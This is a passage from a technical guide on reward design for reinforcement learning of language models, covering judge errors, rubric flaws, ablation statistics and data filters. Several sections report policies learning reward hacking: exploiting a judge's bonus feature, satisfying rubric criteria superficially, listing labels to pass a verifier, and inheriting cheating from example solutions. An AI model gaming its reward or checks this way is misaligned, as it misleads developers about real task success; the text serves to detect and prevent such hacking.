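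Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with language-model judges. They added a bonus to the judge's score for one irrelevant feature, such as a particular format or self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Exploitation began sooner when the feature correlated more closely with good responses in the first 60 steps. On one dataset, it began at step 68 for a feature about equally common in good and bad responses, and at step 460 for one much more common in bad responses. The phrase experiment ran for at most 300 steps, so some of the rare phrases that seemed harmless might have done harm later.

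### What happens to the judge in the running example?

In the running example, the judge accepts 13 of the 597 wrong rollouts it reviews, or 2.2%. This is well below the break-even rate of 7%, at which the judge stops raising the pipeline's J. Now suppose all 13 share a feature that makes the judge accept any response, and no correct rollout has this feature.

If the 1,000 rollouts formed one large group, each of those 13 would get an advantage of +1.26. Correct rollouts would average +1.11, because the pipeline still rejects 7% of them. Training would therefore reinforce these wrong answers more strongly than the average correct one, even though J is 0.90.

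The next table shows what happens as the feature spreads, assuming that the policy's other attempts remain as accurate as before.

| Rollouts with the feature | Wrong rollouts the judge accepts | J of the pipeline | Training reward | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4.3% | 7% | 0.855 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
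| 90% | 94% | −0.01 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The judge reaches its break-even rate when the feature appears in 4.3% of rollouts. When half of the rollouts have it, true accuracy has halved but J is still 0.30. The theory for random errors would predict improvement here, but J is an average, so it doesn't show that one group of wrong responses earns more than the correct ones. In a real run, the other rollouts would probably improve at the same time, so the oracle reward might rise before it fell.

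A second layer might stop the exploit without catching every instance of it. In the example, a response with the feature always earns reward, while other attempts earn it 38% of the time. If a gate blocked half of the exploiting responses, they would still earn reward more often at first, but not once the policy's other attempts succeeded more than half the time. Results from Egashira and colleagues fit this reasoning. When the programming word earned reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy did not fully collapse, and Qwen's began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word earned reward 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it at all.

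### Is the judge wrong, or the rubric?

A judge that grades with a rubric can mislead training by crediting criteria that a response doesn't meet, or by correctly applying a rubric that leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then regraded the responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between judge and panel had to come from different verdicts on the criteria.

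On the untrained policy's medical responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria. In 10.3% of all its verdicts, it gave credit that the panel would have refused. For the stronger judge, the figures were 92.1% and 4.8%.

To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

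| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's starting value of 39% is much higher than its overall 10.3% partly because the calculation covers only new credits. Verdicts that change between checkpoints are often borderline, and a judge is more likely to be wrong on those. The rise is more informative than the starting value, though it can mean that the policy was gaining either more undeserved credits or fewer deserved ones.

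Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided independent evidence of harm. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain. Mistaken credits under the weak judge rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to small models.

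The weak judge's mistakes included giving credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts, treating implied content as stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy does not seem to have discovered a single trick. The stronger judge made a similar mix of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

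Using the stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. After training with that judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

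The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly. Responses became longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that they trained only once per setting.

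The verdicts without a rubric also reflect the judges' instructions, which were to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, so someone who cares mainly about completeness might prefer the trained policy. Still, overall quality fell less with the stronger judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

An oracle that uses the same rubric as the judge can't detect this problem. Both error rates could be zero while the responses got worse, so at least some of the audited responses should be judged without the rubric.

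### What should a developer track during training?

A common warning sign is a training reward that rises while the oracle reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap as the training reward minus the oracle reward, and suggests subtracting the gap at the start of training to separate existing errors from new ones. For pass-or-fail rewards, the gap follows from the error rates and the share of correct responses, c:

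$$R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{oracle}}=\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-c)-\mathrm{FNR}\cdot c$$

In the running example, the gap starts at −1.2 points because false negatives remove slightly more reward than false positives add. A gap near zero may therefore result from errors that cancel out. The gap can also change while the error rates stay the same. If the policy's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, the gap would move to −5.1 points without any exploitation. Measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, shows whether errors are cancelling out and whether the error rates themselves have changed.

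If no oracle is available, a stronger judge can periodically take its place. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much also graded responses to HealthBench questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

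The size of such a gap means little because one judge may simply be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison could still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy's style changes, so they also checked which criteria the training judge credited too generously and how the responses had changed. Both checks pointed to formulaic responses that satisfied the criteria superficially.

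They left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earned reward every time. On science questions, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. Scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

How often to check depends on how quickly an exploit can spread. In most runs where Wang, Hao and colleagues found the policy exploiting the bonus, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of exploitation. The start is hard to predict. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier failed only after about 450 iterations, while Gupta and Joshi cite a study of leaky unit tests in which false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

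Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample its responses, and compare how likely the policy is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it tracks progress only against the rubric. In the runs with the stronger judge, it kept improving while the judges without a rubric still preferred the original model.

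### Which tests can a developer run before training?

The developer can audit the untrained policy's responses to see whether the false positives share a feature. If they do, the developer can measure how common the feature is and its conditional advantage. In the running example, the developer would read the 13 wrong rollouts that the judge accepted. Thirteen mistakes with the same cause would be more worrying than 13 unrelated ones, even though the error rate would be the same.

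Another approach is to change a response or task in a way that should not change the verdict. Xin's audit of rule-based checkers rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical value, so every rejection had to be a false negative and nobody had to label anything. According to Gupta and Joshi, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test for false positives. The task was to find a general rule that explains a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave the right label for each example. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels instead of finding a rule. The researchers detected this by checking the same answer against a version of the task with the same logical structure, where a rule still works but a list of labels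 fails. Training with the original checker produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter check eliminated it.

A simple way to test a judge is to submit responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which four language models accepted between 6% and 81% of such responses on average, and larger models were not reliably better at rejecting them.

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee safety, because training exposes a layer's weaknesses far more persistently than a fixed set of tests does. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that withstood deliberate attacks, yet a policy still learned to exploit it. They also report that training with one judge collapsed on five of ten random seeds, so even one full run without collapse is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

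## How should an ablation of a reward layer be designed?

An ablation compares training runs that are identical except that one layer is removed or changed. The result depends on which other layers are in the pipeline, and chance variation between runs is easy to mistake for an effect of the layer.

### Four ways to compare

Suppose a pipeline without optional layers trains a policy that scores 50 on a benchmark. Adding either layer A or layer B alone raises the score to 55, and adding both raises it to 55.5. The two layers are largely redundant, as two judges would be if they recovered the same wrongly rejected answers.

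A developer could remove one layer at a time from the full pipeline, add one at a time to the base, or train a policy with every combination. With results for every combination, the developer can average a layer's contribution over every order in which the layers could be added. This average is the layer's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. For example, in a two-layer pipeline where layer A contributes 5 points if added first and 0.5 if added second, its Shapley value is 2.75.

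The table also includes a complementary pair, whose layers work only together. One layer might be a lenient judge that recovers correct answers but is easy to exploit, and the other might be a gate that blocks the exploit and does little else.

| | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 50 |
| Either layer alone | 55 | 50.5 |
| Both layers | 55.5 | 55 |
| Credit per layer, by removal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
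| Credit per layer, by addition | 5 | 0.5 |
| Credit per layer, Shapley value | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Interaction | −4.5 | +4 |

Removal makes both redundant layers look nearly useless, but a developer who dropped both would lose 5.5 points. Addition makes the complementary layers look useless, although together they are worth 5 points. The interaction term measures how far the joint gain differs from the sum of the separate gains. If v is the score with a given set of layers,

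$$m(A,B)=v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but they are almost the same in these two opposite cases. They also don't predict the effect of a particular change, since removing one redundant layer reduces the gain by 0.5 points, not by its Shapley value of 2.75. A report that gives Shapley values should therefore give the interactions too.

With L layers, removing or adding one layer at a time requires training L + 1 configurations, while an exact Shapley value requires training all 2^L combinations. For two layers, that is 3 configurations versus 4, and for five layers, 6 versus 32. Averaging each layer's contribution over a few random orders of adding the layers approximates the Shapley value with fewer configurations.

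When a developer trains every combination of layers, each run provides evidence about every layer. To get 16 runs with and 16 runs without each of five layers, the developer needs 96 runs if they remove one layer at a time, but only 32 if they train each combination once. However, the 32 runs measure each layer's average effect over all combinations, not its effect in the pipeline the developer plans to use. Estimating an interaction between two layers as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs.

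Short runs can narrow down the combinations of layers before longer runs confirm the result. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) applied this approach to pretraining runs of two to ten minutes, then repeated six configurations with five seeds each. The interaction between configuration and run length accounted for 10.8% of the variance, so differences in short runs did not carry over exactly to longer ones. A short reinforcement learning run may also end before the policy finds an exploit.

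### One gain, three different credits

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, studied search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. They divided the agent's output into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. They then measured all 16 combinations in which either the trained or the untrained model filled each role. They used the results to attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to these roles, but the same arithmetic can attribute a gain to reward layers.

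The next table shows results for two models on 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, in percentage points of exact-match accuracy. The removal columns are calculated from the published interaction terms.

| Role | Llama-3.2-3B: addition | Removal | Shapley | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: addition | Removal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
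| Decision | −2.5 | 19.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Query | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Answer | 7.0 | 17.8 | 10.8 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The Llama model gained 31.6 points in total. Trained reasoning alone added almost nothing, but removing it from the trained agent lowered the score by 25.7 points. Much of its benefit came from combining it with trained decisions about when to search, an interaction of +8.8 points. The Qwen model gained 19.5 points in total, less than the 34.6-point sum of its four separate gains, because the roles overlapped. All six of its pairwise interactions were negative.

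Small interactions are hard to distinguish from noise. Each score varied by about 1 point between evaluations. If these errors are independent, a pairwise term, which combines four scores, has an error of about 2 points, and the four-way term, which combines all 16, has an error of about 4 points. The credit each role receives also depends on the metric. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the final-answer role received 38% of the gain under exact matching and −5% under more lenient scoring, which suggests that this model had mainly learned the answer format.

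Chandradevan and colleagues could test 16 combinations because they only had to mix two existing models while generating text. A similar analysis of four reward layers would need at least 16 training runs, and several times that to average out random variation between runs.

### What should stay the same?

The runs with and without the layer should start from the same model and use the same tasks, seeds, number of steps, rollouts per prompt and training settings. The baseline should be a policy trained without the layer, not the untrained model. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Training on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning raised a model's score on unfamiliar tasks by 51.8 points, but training on the examples alone accounted for 51.5 of them.

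*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) kept everything fixed except the unit tests that determined the reward. Both arms used the same 250 programming tasks, five seeds and 400 steps. One arm used the original tests and the other used a much larger set of automatically generated ones. The two sets had no tests in common for 313 of the benchmark's 378 tasks. Because the larger set replaced the original tests, the experiment measured the effect of exchanging one layer for another, which may differ from the effect of adding the new tests as a gate.

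If a layer adds time to each training step, the arms with and without it can't be matched on both steps and compute. In the time that Huang and colleagues spent training with their language-model judge, for example, the arm without it could have trained for about a quarter more steps. Saving checkpoints from the arm without the layer at both equal steps and equal compute allows both comparisons from one set of runs. The equal-steps comparison shows whether the layer provides a better training signal, and the equal-compute comparison shows whether the compute would have been better spent on more training.

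Removing a layer can also change the scale of the reward. GRPO cancels this change by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but some variants skip that step. With those variants, removing one of two summed rewards makes the updates smaller, as a lower learning rate would. Rescaling the remaining reward to its previous spread avoids this. With or without the division, removing a layer increases the influence of the layers that remain in the sum.

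Removing a layer can also change how many groups produce a gradient. In the running example, suppose 5% of rollouts are correct on every prompt and the errors are random. The checker alone would accept at least one rollout in 32% of groups of eight, and adding the judge would raise that to 45%. About 40% more groups would then affect the policy, though in some of the added groups the only accepted rollouts are wrong.

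Sagtani and Garg suggest that reinforcement learning added so little in their experiment because too few groups contained answers with different scores. After the model was trained on examples, its three sampled answers received identical scores on 95 of the 160 harder tasks it had not fully mastered. Recording the acceptance rate, the share of groups with a gradient, update size and response length in every arm would show whether a layer changed any of these along with the accuracy of the reward.

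### A placebo layer

A developer can separate the value of a layer's judgment from these side effects by replacing the layer with random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The judge in the running example accepts 41 of the 653 rollouts that the checker rejected, or 6.3%, so its placebo would accept each of those 653 with probability 6.3%.

| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | All accepted | J |
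|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 344 | 3 | 347 | 0.855 |
| Checker and placebo | 347.5 | 40.5 | 388 | 0.801 |
| Checker and judge | 372 | 16 | 388 | 0.903 |

The placebo and the judge give the same number of rewards, but the placebo's extra rewards carry no information about correctness. If a policy trained with the judge does better than one trained with the placebo, the reason is probably the judge's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If the two policies do equally well and both beat one trained with the checker alone, the benefit came from something else, such as more groups with a gradient. If the policy trained with the judge does worse, it may have learned to exploit the judge, which it cannot do with the placebo's random decisions.

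A placebo that matches only the judge's overall acceptance rate won't match the number of rewards in every group, because the judge's acceptances cluster on certain prompts. A stricter placebo runs the judge and then shuffles its verdicts among the rejected rollouts for the same prompt. This keeps the number of rewards in each group the same and follows the judge's acceptance rate as the policy changes. It also takes as much compute as the real layer. If the layer gives graded scores, shuffling them within each group keeps their spread.

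*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a change to GRPO that weights correct responses by their probability. The control kept the same responses and the same total weight but removed the dependence on probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method beat GRPO by an average of 2.2 points and the control by 1.4. More than a third of the gain therefore did not depend on probability.

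### How many runs are enough?

Two runs with the same pipeline end with different scores because they sample different rollouts. If σ is the standard deviation of the final score between such runs, the number of runs per arm needed to detect a true difference Δ is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With 16 runs per arm, an ablation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. With five runs per arm, the difference must be about 1.8 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, or 2.0 with a t-test, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation.

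*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on reinforcement learning with small budgets, applies the formula to a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Most of the standard deviations measured recently are much lower, including those for reasoning in *QLPO* (2026), *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity*, for programming in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), for search in *SD-Search* (2026) and for questions about images in *PRIOR* (2026).

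| Source | What the score measures | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QLPO* | Average of five benchmarks, 3B and 7B models | 3 each | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Average of six mathematics benchmarks, 1.5B and 7B models | 3 each | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 0.4 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Hard programming problems, 7B and 32B models | 3 each | 0.7–1.0 and below 0.5 |
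| *SD-Search* | Average over search questions, 3B model | 5 | 0.8 |
| *PRIOR* | Questions about images, 7B model from two starting points | 3 each | 0.2 and 1.1 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, four runs per arm would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise. If the estimate is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 3.1, so a developer planning a small ablation should assume a higher value. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting the 0.6-point gain that Huang and colleagues found with their fine-tuned verifier would take 11 runs per arm.

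Scores averaged over several benchmarks vary less than scores on a single benchmark. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, the standard deviation was 0.4 for the average and 1.2 for the 2024 AIME problems alone. Comparisons of projected final performance need a wide margin. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to each run to estimate the score it would eventually approach, and reports an error margin of 2 points on this estimate, based on three repeated runs.

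Using the same seeds in both arms sometimes reduces the noise. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three shared seeds. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.2, but it would be about 0.8 if the runs in the two arms were unrelated. Sharing seeds didn't help in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026). On AIME problems, the new method scored 1.0 point above GRPO with the seed used for the main results, but 0.1 and 0.5 points below it with the other two. Once the rewards differ, the two policies produce different rollouts, and a shared seed no longer keeps them similar.

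### When the seed is not the main source of variation

Runs with the same seed may still give different results. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct its mistakes on websites. For a correction that required clicking in the right place, five runs had success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. In three tasks, they varied the seed and the sample of training data separately. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the data sample, which explained 48% in the hardest task, and from differences between runs with identical settings. An ablation on one fixed set of training tasks therefore doesn't show whether the layer would help with another set.

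In the hardest task, the outcomes of ten runs seemed to form two groups, with about a 30% chance of failure. The evidence for two groups was weak (p = 0.07), but the possibility matters for reward layers because some judges cause collapse on only some seeds. If a layer makes 30% of runs collapse, the chance of seeing no collapse is 34% with three runs and 17% with five, and it falls below 5% only with nine. An average describes such outcomes badly, so the results should include every run and the number that collapsed.

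Evaluation also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Using more problems and sampling more answers per problem reduces this noise, and usually takes far less compute than another training run.

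*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated mazes, accounts for seed and evaluation noise separately when calculating the number of runs. The same approach works for language models. Suppose the seed standard deviation is 0.5 points. Answering each of 500 test problems once might add 1.7 points of sampling noise. With 16 answers per problem, that noise falls to 0.4 points, and the comparison needs about a seventh as many training runs.

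### Showing that a layer makes little difference

A small experiment can miss a large effect, so a layer may be useful even if removing it makes no statistically significant difference. To show that the pipeline works about as well without the layer, a developer can use a non-inferiority test. Before training, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable drop in performance. If the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drop is below the margin, the test supports removing the layer.

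Zhang set a margin of 1.5 points for the loss from using the original unit tests instead of the larger set. The estimated loss was 0.20 points with an upper limit of 0.75, so the original tests met the margin. With five seeds, the two-sided 90% interval extended 0.6 to 0.8 points on either side of the estimate, so the result rules out a loss of 1.5 points but not one of 0.5. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points, a margin of 0.5 points would require about 13 runs per arm for an 80% chance of meeting it when the true loss is zero.

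Preregistration, which means fixing the analysis before seeing the results, prevents a developer from choosing the margin, metric or seeds that make a layer look best. *Memory or a Clock?* also fixed its 30 seeds in advance by a written rule, so nobody could add runs until a difference appeared. For a reward layer, the plan should also specify which checkpoint to report and how to handle runs that crash or collapse.

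Zhang's results show what can happen without such a plan. After seeing the data, Zhang found that the larger test set improved results by 1.6 points on held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. Zhang tried 106 of the many reasonable ways to define this group of tasks, and adjusting for the choice gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.39. Zhang labels the result exploratory, and it remains a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

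Sagtani and Garg preregistered the wording of their conclusions. They would describe a gain under about a point as "modest but measurable" if its interval excluded zero, and they used that phrase for the 0.33-point gain from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks. The interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68 points, but they trained with one seed, so it covered variation between tasks and not between seeds, which preregistration can't correct. A seed standard deviation of 0.5 points, common in the table above, would be larger than the gain.

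### Choosing the checkpoint and the grader

Reporting the best checkpoint of each run inflates the scores. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each evaluation has a random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Verma describes a search agent whose best checkpoint scored 66.7% on the roughly 36 trivia questions used to select it, and later scored 55.6% on 500 questions.

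This inflation cancels out between arms only if they have the same number of checkpoints and equally noisy scores. Reporting the peak score also hides a late collapse like the one Huang and colleagues saw. Reporting the final checkpoint, as Sagtani and Garg did, avoids both problems. If the developer would stop training early in practice, researchers can choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another, with the same stopping rule in every arm.

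The grader that evaluates the policies must be different from the layer under test. In the earlier example, evaluating with the exploited judge would have made the policy look highly successful while its true accuracy collapsed. Another model from the same family may share the judge's errors, so hidden tests, answers that are easy to check exactly, or human labels are safer.

Sahu and Pandey had this problem because one verifier selected their test cases, supplied the corrections for training and determined which actions counted as correct. They therefore also checked the websites' databases, independently of the verifier, to see whether the agent had completed its task. By this check, the trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on one site and the untrained agent in 0 of 15.

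Zhang's evaluation is only partly independent because it used the same kind of generated tests that supplied one arm's reward, although on different tasks. This could favor the arm trained with those tests, but that arm was only 0.20 points ahead, so the overlap does not weaken the conclusion that the original tests did little harm on average.

### Why include a random reward?

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. A comparison with the untrained model would therefore have made random rewards look almost three quarters as effective as true ones. The theory for random errors predicts no improvement here, because a random reward has a J of zero.

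A training arm with random rewards shows how much of the gain a model can achieve without information about correctness. It replaces the whole pipeline, whereas a placebo layer replaces one layer and keeps the rest. If a model does nearly as well with random rewards as with true ones, it is a poor choice for testing a layer because better grading has little room to show an effect.

There are at least three explanations for the gains:

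- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues attribute them to GRPO's limit on how much one update can change the policy. This limit can favor responses that the model already finds likely, so training strengthens its existing habits, which in this model are often good ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's responses are and does not supply a useful learning signal.
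- **Memorization.** *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training leads Qwen2.5 models to retrieve answers they memorized earlier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the technical report for Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in the MATH dataset are so similar.
- **Abilities that the prompt brings out.** *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained random tokens in place of a question. When the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result.

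The OLMo-2 experiment shows that a model can improve without seeing any real questions during training, and the same paper reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This result doesn't rule out memorization in Qwen2.5-Math, and more than one explanation may hold for the same model. Test problems written after the model's release would prevent it from recalling their answers but wouldn't remove the other two effects. The random-reward arm detects all three effects but doesn't separate them.

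Results from one model family may not apply to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for a share of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. A layer that removed those errors would have seemed to add at most 4 points if it had been tested only on the Qwen model. Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two more model families, and the exploratory gain on weakly tested tasks did not replicate cleanly in either.

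## How is a filter measured, when it removes data instead of scoring it?

A filter gives no scores, so its errors don't appear as wrong rewards. The event to count is a removal. A filter's precision is the share of removed items that it should have removed, and its recall is the share of items it should have removed that it did remove. What it should remove depends on where it acts:

| The filter removes | What it should remove | When it usually acts |
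|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tasks that are broken, duplicated or too easy | Before training |
| Groups of rollouts | Groups whose rollouts all deserve the same reward | At every step |
| Single rollouts | Truncated or malformed responses that would get a misleading reward | At every step |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) requires every task to have a noise-free reward. A task must include all the instructions and context a solver needs, give the same answer the same reward every time, and reward only real solutions.

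### A filter on tasks

Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks, 10% of them broken. A filter removes 80% of the broken tasks and 15% of the sound ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 1,350 | 7,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,150 | 7,850 | 10,000 |

The filter's recall is 80%, but its precision is only 37% (800 of 2,150), because sound tasks outnumber broken ones nine to one. Filtering reduces the share of broken tasks from 10% to 2.5%.

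The developer can estimate these figures by checking random samples of removed and kept tasks. Checking 200 removed tasks gives the precision to within about 7 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the few broken tasks among those the filter kept. If 10 of 400 kept tasks prove broken, the number of broken tasks left could be from about 80 to 320, which puts recall between 72% and 91%.

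These rates count all broken tasks equally, although some do much more harm than others. A task is unsolvable if no response can earn reward, and it only wastes rollouts, whereas a task that rewards cheating teaches the policy to cheat. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 broken tasks are unsolvable and 300 reward cheating. A filter that removes all 700 unsolvable tasks but only 100 of the others still has a recall of 80%, even though it misses two thirds of the tasks that reward cheating. A filter that removes tasks with no successful attempts would miss many of these, since they tend to look easy.

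Even a small amount of cheating left in the data can matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of six models that first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Selecting the examples by true reward removed this inherited cheating.

### Which sound tasks does the filter remove?

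Losing 15% of the sound tasks would matter little if they were a random 15%. But many filters rely on how often a model solves a task, and a hard task can look like a broken one because the model may fail every attempt at either. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 52% with 32 attempts and 85% with eight.

Filters that use a verifier can have the same bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. A filter that used this verifier to remove tasks with few accepted responses would remove many hard tasks that the policy can already solve.

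Tasks that are too hard now may become useful later. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a filter that samples several answers to each question before reinforcement learning and keeps those questions with a success rate in a chosen range. During training, the developers filtered the remaining data again with newer checkpoints, so that the selection reflected the policy's current ability.

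### Removing the same number of tasks at random

Comparing a policy trained on the filtered tasks with one trained on all of them measures several effects at once. The filtered set is cleaner, but it is also smaller and may be easier. With a fixed number of steps, the policy also trains on each remaining task 27% more often.

A control that removes 2,150 tasks at random has the same size as the filtered set. To match its difficulty too, the developer removes as many tasks from each difficulty level as the filter did. Suppose 3,000 of the sound tasks are hard, all the broken tasks look hard, and the filter removes 1,050 hard sound tasks and 300 easy ones:

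| Training set | Easy, sound | Hard, sound | Broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Filter | 5,700 | 1,950 | 200 | 7,850 |
| Random removal | 4,710 | 2,355 | 785 | 7,850 |
| Random removal, matched for difficulty | 5,700 | 1,613 | 537 | 7,850 |

The filter could do worse than plain random removal because it leaves fewer hard tasks, even though it finds most of the broken ones. The matched control has the same mix of easy-looking and hard-looking tasks as the filtered set, so a difference between the two shows whether the filter can tell hard tasks from broken ones. The comparison can't be interpreted if the filter removes every task at one difficulty level, because the control must then remove the same tasks. Rating difficulty with a stronger model than the policy reduces this problem.

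The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a size-matched control from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. To test the effect of adding 10,709 truncated reasoning samples, the developers also ran the training with 10,709 randomly chosen samples instead. The same design would suit filters in reinforcement learning.

### Equal rollouts or equal updates?

Filters on groups need a different control. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter called dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The dropped groups had no gradient, so any benefit comes from the groups that replace them.

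Suppose a batch holds 512 groups and half of all groups have uniform rewards. The filter then has to sample 1,024 groups to fill a batch:

| | Updates | Groups sampled | Groups with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 512,000 | 256,000 |
| Filter, equal updates | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 512,000 |
| Filter, equal rollouts | 500 | 512,000 | 256,000 |

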